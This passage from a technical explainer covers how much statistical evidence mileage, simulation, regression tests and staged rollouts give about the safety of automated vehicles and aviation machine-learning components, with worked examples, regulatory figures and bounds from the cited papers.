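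Companies can replay each driver takeover in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done next, although the result depends on how the simulated traffic reacts. A company can also lower its takeover count without improving its software, by testing on quieter streets or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Takeovers are more useful inside a company, where engineers can examine each one and compare two versions of the software on the same routes.

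### Mileage in the rules

Regulators use mileage in several ways, but few treat it as proof of safety. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before testing passenger cars without one, and another 50,000 before carrying the public. It is unconfirmed whether the final rules kept those figures. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so driving that far without one is almost no evidence about injuries. Such a minimum can reveal software that fails every few thousand miles, and it ensures that the company has driven in the area it applies for.

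Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, gives an indicative acceptance rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle creates no unreasonable risk. By the rule of three, demonstrating the indicative rate takes 30 million hours without a death. If taxis average 15 miles per hour, that is 450 million miles, well beyond Waymo's total so far. Until it has that mileage, a manufacturer has to argue from simulation, track tests and analysis.

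The new UN rules for automated driving systems set no minimum mileage. They rely on the manufacturer's safety case, tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports of performance in service. Mileage is used later to check the safety case and is not a condition for approval.

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, makes the most explicit use of service hours. Its "proven in use" clause lets a manufacturer reuse a component without repeating all the development work if the component has a long enough service record. The required hours depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A for the least demanding functions to D for the most demanding. A component with no safety-related incidents needs the following hours of service:

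| Level | Highest allowed incident rate | Incident-free hours | Time for 1 million cars driven 400 hours a year | Time for 4,000 taxis driven 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 1 in 10 million hours | 12 million | 11 days | 5 months |
| ASIL B and C | 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million | 4 months | 4 years |
| ASIL D | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1.2 billion | 3 years | 41 years |

The required hours come from the same formula as the rule of three, but with 70% confidence instead of 95%, so the multiplier is 1.2 rather than 3. At 95% confidence, ASIL D would take 3 billion hours, the same as demonstrating aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

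The clause suits a part such as a brake controller that a manufacturer fits unchanged to a million cars. A driverless fleet is too small to qualify at the higher levels. The standard also requires that the component and its conditions of use stay the same, or that the manufacturer show any difference does not affect safety. Companies retrain driving software far more often than they redesign a brake controller.

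## Deciding how much of the accumulated evidence still counts

A failure rate applies to one version of a system in one mix of conditions. Developers of automated vehicles keep changing both, and after each change an assessor has to decide how much the earlier record still counts. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, current practice often either reuses the whole record or discards it. In many cases an assessor can instead calculate a partial weight for the record.

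### A new mix of conditions

Suppose a taxi fleet has driven 100 million miles without a failure, 100,000 of them in heavy fog. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 per 100 million miles. For fog alone the bound is 3 per 100,000 miles, because only the foggy miles are evidence about fog. The company now opens a service in which 5% of the miles are foggy. Weighting the two bounds by their new shares gives

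0.05 × 3/100,000 + 0.95 × 3/99,900,000 ≈ 1.53 per million miles

This is about 51 times the original bound, although the cars are the same and their actual failure rate may have risen only slightly. The bound rises so much because the record contains very little fog.

The method also guarantees only 90% confidence in the sum, because each of the two bounds can be too low 5% of the time. Using a 97.5% bound for each part restores 95% confidence but raises the total to 1.88 per million.

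With no failures on record, a better method is to work out how many miles of the new service the old record can represent. The new service would meet 100,000 miles of fog in 2 million miles of driving, so the old record contains a sample of 2 million miles of the new service, with 100,000 in fog and 1.9 million in other conditions. The rule of three gives that sample an upper bound of 1.5 failures per million miles at 95% confidence. The other 98 million miles don't lower the bound. In 2017, Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo published a more general treatment for systems tested on a different mix of demands from the one they meet in use.

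The most direct remedy is to drive more in fog. Another 4.9 million failure-free foggy miles would bring the bound back to 3 per 100 million, whereas extra miles in clear weather would leave it at 1.5 per million. The company could also avoid fog. If a runtime monitor kept the taxis out of 95% of the foggy miles, fog would make up about 0.26% of the remaining driving, and the bound would be about 8 per 100 million. This assumes that the fog the monitor misses is no more dangerous than the fog in the record.

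Moving to easier conditions reduces the evidence much less. If 5% of the 100 million miles had been foggy and the new city had only 0.1% fog, the record would still count as about 95 million miles.

These calculations require a log that records which miles were foggy. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety, and add that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where a future fleet will operate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a log that stores the software version, the input and the driving conditions for every decision of a safety monitor. They find that if such a log records errors without separating missed hazards from false alarms, the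 resulting safety claims can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

### Conditions that are probably no worse

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or dense traffic in poor light, make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The aim is to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

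They apply conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits these statements. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is as safe as winter.

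The 90% figure is the weak point in the calculation. Weather and traffic statistics support it without determining it, and they cover only the hazards that someone thought to list. Summer may bring fewer wet roads and more cyclists. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same.

### Starting again after an update

Some standards require the count of miles or hours to start again after any change. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past experience only for an identical system in identical conditions. The drone rules that freeze a design before its test flights follow the same principle. The principle makes sense for a learned component because retraining can change its answers on inputs that the developers never meant to affect.

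Salako and colleagues find such rules too strict. They accept that a small change can greatly reduce reliability, but say this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Discarding it does the most harm where the required failure rate is so low that there is never enough evidence. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that a fatal crash may force a redesign that makes the data on deaths obsolete.

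Restarting the mileage count with each software release loses more information about rare failures than about common ones. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, and receives new software every month. Each version then drives about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, which is enough to judge each version's injury rate separately. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would cause only about 0.2 deaths, so a company that restarted its count every month would never learn whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

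The opposite position is to treat all the miles as one record. This is safe if each version is at least as good as the one before, because the older miles then make the fleet look worse than it is. Salako and colleagues give examples of evidence for such a claim:

- The developer adds an independent safety monitor and changes nothing else. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed.
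- The developer removes known defects. This usually helps, but a repair can introduce a new defect.
- The developer builds the replacement with methods that have produced more reliable systems in the past. This is evidence about such systems in general, and the new one may be an exception.

Retraining a network most resembles the second case, but it is harder to trust than an ordinary repair. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to fix a machine-learning system may make its failure rate rise and fall without clear improvement.

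### The value of a "no worse" claim

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express the claim as a probability c that the new system fails no more often than the old one. If the old system's failure probability is known to be p, the worst expected failure probability of the new one is

1 − c(1 − p)

For an old system that fails once in 10,000 uses and a confidence of 99%, this is about 1 in 99. It is so high because the assessor has not ruled out, within the remaining 1%, that the system fails every time. A few tests would rule that out, so the claim is useful only when combined with some operation of the new version.

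Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's reliability distribution as the prior for the new one gives results that are too optimistic after testing, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In an invented example, the old system fails either once in 10 uses or once in 1,000, with equal probability. The new version improves the bad case to once in 100, leaves the good case alone, and then passes 100 tests. With the old system's prior, the expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, because a system that fails once in 10 uses would almost never pass all 100 tests. With the correct prior it is about 1 in 280, because a system that fails once in 100 uses passes them all more than a third of the time.

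Zhao and colleagues calculated how many further miles the next version would need for the taxi fleet with 69 million miles and no deaths. With a 90% prior, that record was enough to show that the first version is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the next version is no worse than the first, the next version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

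The last figure is more than the 69 million miles that the first version needed, because the 90% prior applies only to the first version and the second benefits from it only through the "no worse" claim. Salako and colleagues avoid this by assuming the assessor is 90% confident that each version is 100 times safer than human drivers. If the human death rate is rounded to 1 per 100 million miles, a version assessed alone then needs 75.5 million miles without a death. The table applies their formula to an assessor who is also 95% confident that the new version is no worse.

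| Miles without a death, old version | Miles without a death that the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

In the first two rows, the requirement is usefully lower than for a fresh start. The third row shows that an extremely long clean record can make it higher. Such a record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, so a new version can easily be worse while still fitting the assessor's 5% doubt.

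A developer needs evidence to be confident that an update is no worse than the previous version, and Salako and colleagues suggest using the history of similar changes. By the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), 18 updates that all turned out no worse would justify 95% confidence that the next one will be no worse, and 99% would take 98 updates. But the developer would have to know that none of those updates raised the death rate, and too few miles are driven between updates to show that. The history is more convincing for injury crashes, which are more common.

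### Regression tests

A regression test runs the new version on cases that the old version has already faced. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which concerns software for analysing scientific data, gives a formula that also applies here:

e(new) = e(old) + q⁺ − q⁻

The new version's error rate equals the old version's rate plus the rate of newly introduced errors, q⁺, minus the rate of errors the update removed. Adding an upper bound on the old rate to an upper bound on q⁺ therefore gives an upper bound on the new rate.

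Suppose flight records show that the old runway detector misses at most 1 runway in 1,000 approaches. Engineers run the old and new versions on 30,000 other representative approaches, and the new version never misses a runway that the old one found. Then q⁺, the rate of such misses, is at most 1 in 10,000, and the new version misses at most 1.1 runways in 1,000 approaches. Since this combines two 95% bounds, the confidence is at least 90%. A person has to check only the images on which the two versions disagree. The method works best after a small change. If a change alters many answers, a direct test of the new version is better.

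A long series of updates weakens the argument. If each of 12 updates could add errors in 1 of every 10,000 approaches, together they could add errors in 12 of every 10,000, and each of the 12 bounds might be wrong. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, proposes comparing the latest version directly with the first, which needs only one margin of error. That margin grows with the number of changes developers have tried on the same stored tests, because repeated selection favours versions that happen to suit those tests.

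A regression test can expose a bad update within hours, but passing the test does not show that deaths are rare. It would take 300 million representative miles without a new fatal error to show that an update adds at most one per 100 million miles.

Recorded drives are also limited because they are not closed-loop tests. If the new version brakes where the old one kept going, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty for interventions on the road, where a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on how they model the other drivers.

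### Releasing a version in stages

A developer can also limit the risk while collecting new evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for airliners. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by the time of the paper. No one can show before certification that an aircraft type will be safe for that many flights. But regulators initially need confidence only in a small fleet's first six months, and flights in those months then provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

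Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast such a fleet may grow. If an assessor is 92% confident that a system has no design fault that could cause an accident, a period without accidents supports 95% confidence that there will be none over about five times as much future operation. For a fleet of fixed size, two months without accidents supports that confidence for the next ten months. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the confidence extends for only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already run, because the growing fleet accumulates operation faster.

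Few people would be 92% sure that a learned driver has no such fault, and Bishop and colleagues reserve this case for simple vehicles in places like mines and factories. For road vehicles they give a more cautious example, in which one test car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months without an accident would support 90% confidence in no accidents over the next 39 vehicle-months, or about four months for nine cars. An accident would invalidate this argument, and so would an update unless the developer could show that it made the cars no worse.

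After an update, a company could apply the same idea by installing the new version on a few taxis and leaving the old one on the rest. Both versions would then run in the same weather and traffic, so a difference in their error rates would be easier to attribute to the software.

### Simulated and accelerated miles

Simulation can produce far more exposure than roads can, especially with the importance sampling described earlier. For n simulated encounters, the estimated failure probability is

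(1/n) Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the encounters x that end in failure

where p(x) is how often the encounter occurs in real traffic and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose a taxi crashes in one encounter in a million. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, and so 96 million ordinary encounters. If the tester makes the dangerous ones 10,000 times as common, a crash occurs in about 1 encounter in 100, and 9,600 encounters are enough.

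It is hard to decide which behaviour to make more common, because a crash can result from many small actions by several drivers. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated surrounding vehicles to make this choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly here because almost every moment in traffic is uneventful and provides no useful signal. Their method removes these moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. The trained vehicles occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre, and the weights correct for how much more often they do so than real drivers.

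They reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real automated car on test tracks, where it responded to simulated traffic. With a 10,000-fold speed-up, RAND's 275 million miles would fall to 27,500.

Those 27,500 miles would stand for 275 million miles in the modelled traffic, but they are evidence about real roads only if three conditions hold. The traffic model must have the right frequencies. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as it assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins is ten times too low. The simulated sensors, software and vehicle must fail in the same situations as the real ones. The simulator must also include every important cause of failure, because weighting cannot correct for an event that never occurs in it.

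The last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose a simulation puts the failure rate from all modelled causes at 1 per billion miles, and the real fleet has driven 100 million miles without a failure. The real miles only bound the failure rate from unmodelled causes at 3 per 100 million miles. Without further evidence that unmodelled causes are rare, the total failure rate has roughly the same bound, and simulating another billion miles wouldn't lower it.

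Evidence since 2025 is mixed on how well simulation results carry over to real conditions. Curcio and colleagues trained controllers in a simulator that also worked on a real drone. They propose the size of a controller's verified region as a sign that it is ready for use, which is reasonable for choosing between controllers but does not give a failure rate. For perception, Agnihotri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores in synthetic and real fog, so simulated foggy miles would be a poor substitute for the missing miles in the taxi example. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad still listed a validated simulator among the usual requirements of accelerated testing.

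Simulated miles can still count indirectly, through an assessor's prior. Zhao and colleagues say that failure-free simulation can raise the assessor's prior confidence that a system meets its engineering goal. By their formula, raising that confidence from 80% to 90% cuts the failure-free road miles needed to match human drivers from 144 million to 69 million. The assessor has to justify the increase and should limit it if there are doubts about the simulator.

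### Estimating reliability cell by cell

The safety region and the failure count can be combined in one calculation. A developer divides the ODD into cells, measures the failure probability in each, and weights it by the cell's share of the operational profile. Some share p₀ of actual use will fall in conditions that no test covered. The cautious assumption is that the component always fails there:

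λ ≤ p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ + p₀

Each u is an upper bound on the failure probability in one cell. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed a version for neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). Their cells are small neighbourhoods of inputs that share one correct answer, and for each cell the researchers estimate how often the network is wrong and how often real inputs fall there. They demonstrated the method on simplified cases and acknowledged that it is hard to scale up and that correctly labelled data are scarce. Cells defined by written conditions are coarser, but a developer can run many tests in each one.

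The table works through invented figures for the runway detector. Each bound has 98.3% confidence, so that all three hold together with at least 95% confidence.

| Cell | Share of approaches | Tests | Misses | Upper bound on miss probability | Misses per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 80% | 30,000 | 0 | 1 in 7,300 | 109 |
| Light haze | 15% | 3,000 | 0 | 1 in 730 | 205 |
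| Low sun | 4.9% | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 130 | 380 |
| Not covered by any test | 0.1% | 0 | – | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100% | 34,000 | 2 | 1 in 590 | 1,694 |

The conditions that no test covered make up a thousandth of the approaches but account for more than half of the total. Ten times as many tests in clear air would reduce the total by only about 6%. Finding out what the uncovered approaches have in common, or fitting a monitor that recognises them, would help much more. If a monitor caught 90% of them and the pilot switched to other guidance, the total would fall to about 800 per million.

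The shares are also subject to error. One standard estimate of the uncovered share divides the number of conditions that appeared exactly once in the flight records by the number of flights. If 10 conditions appeared once in 10,000 recorded approaches, the estimate is that about 0.1% of future approaches will involve a new condition. If the actual share were 0.5%, the total would more than triple.

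Smaller cells describe the conditions more accurately but leave fewer tests in each. If a developer split every cell in the table into ten, each part would have a tenth of the tests, so with no failures its bound would be at least ten times as high. Adding up hundreds of such bounds gives a total too high to be useful.

### Claiming mileage only inside the safety region

The safety region determines where the developer can draw the cells. In the earlier example, the detector's ODD extended to 6,000 metres from the runway, but in light haze it met its requirement only up to 5,200 metres. Suppose all 3,000 haze tests in the table took place within 5,200 metres. They provide evidence about that part of the approach, but not about the part of the ODD between 5,200 and 6,000 metres.

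The developer therefore has to split the haze cell at the boundary. Suppose that on a tenth of hazy approaches the crew relies on the detector beyond 5,200 metres, and that tests there put an upper bound of 1 in 20 on the miss probability. Those approaches are 1.5% of all approaches and could contribute 750 misses per million, which raises the total from 1,694 to about 2,420. If most of the tests came from the easier side of the boundary, merging the results from both sides would hide this increase.

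The aircraft could instead withhold the detector's guidance in haze until it is within 5,200 metres. The sum would then exclude the 750 misses, but the pilot would get guidance later, and the developer would have to count how often the system that measures haze and distance fails to apply the limit. Hours flown beyond the limit would no longer count towards the detector's record, even if nothing went wrong.

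Where a proof covers a cell, the developer can replace the measured failure probability with a bound on how often the proof's assumptions fail. In the landing example, the 299 approaches on which the error and gust limits were checked support a bound of 1% for approaches of that kind. If an update changes the network, the conditions in which its errors stay within the limit may change, so the developer has to check the limit again before adding new flights to the old cells.
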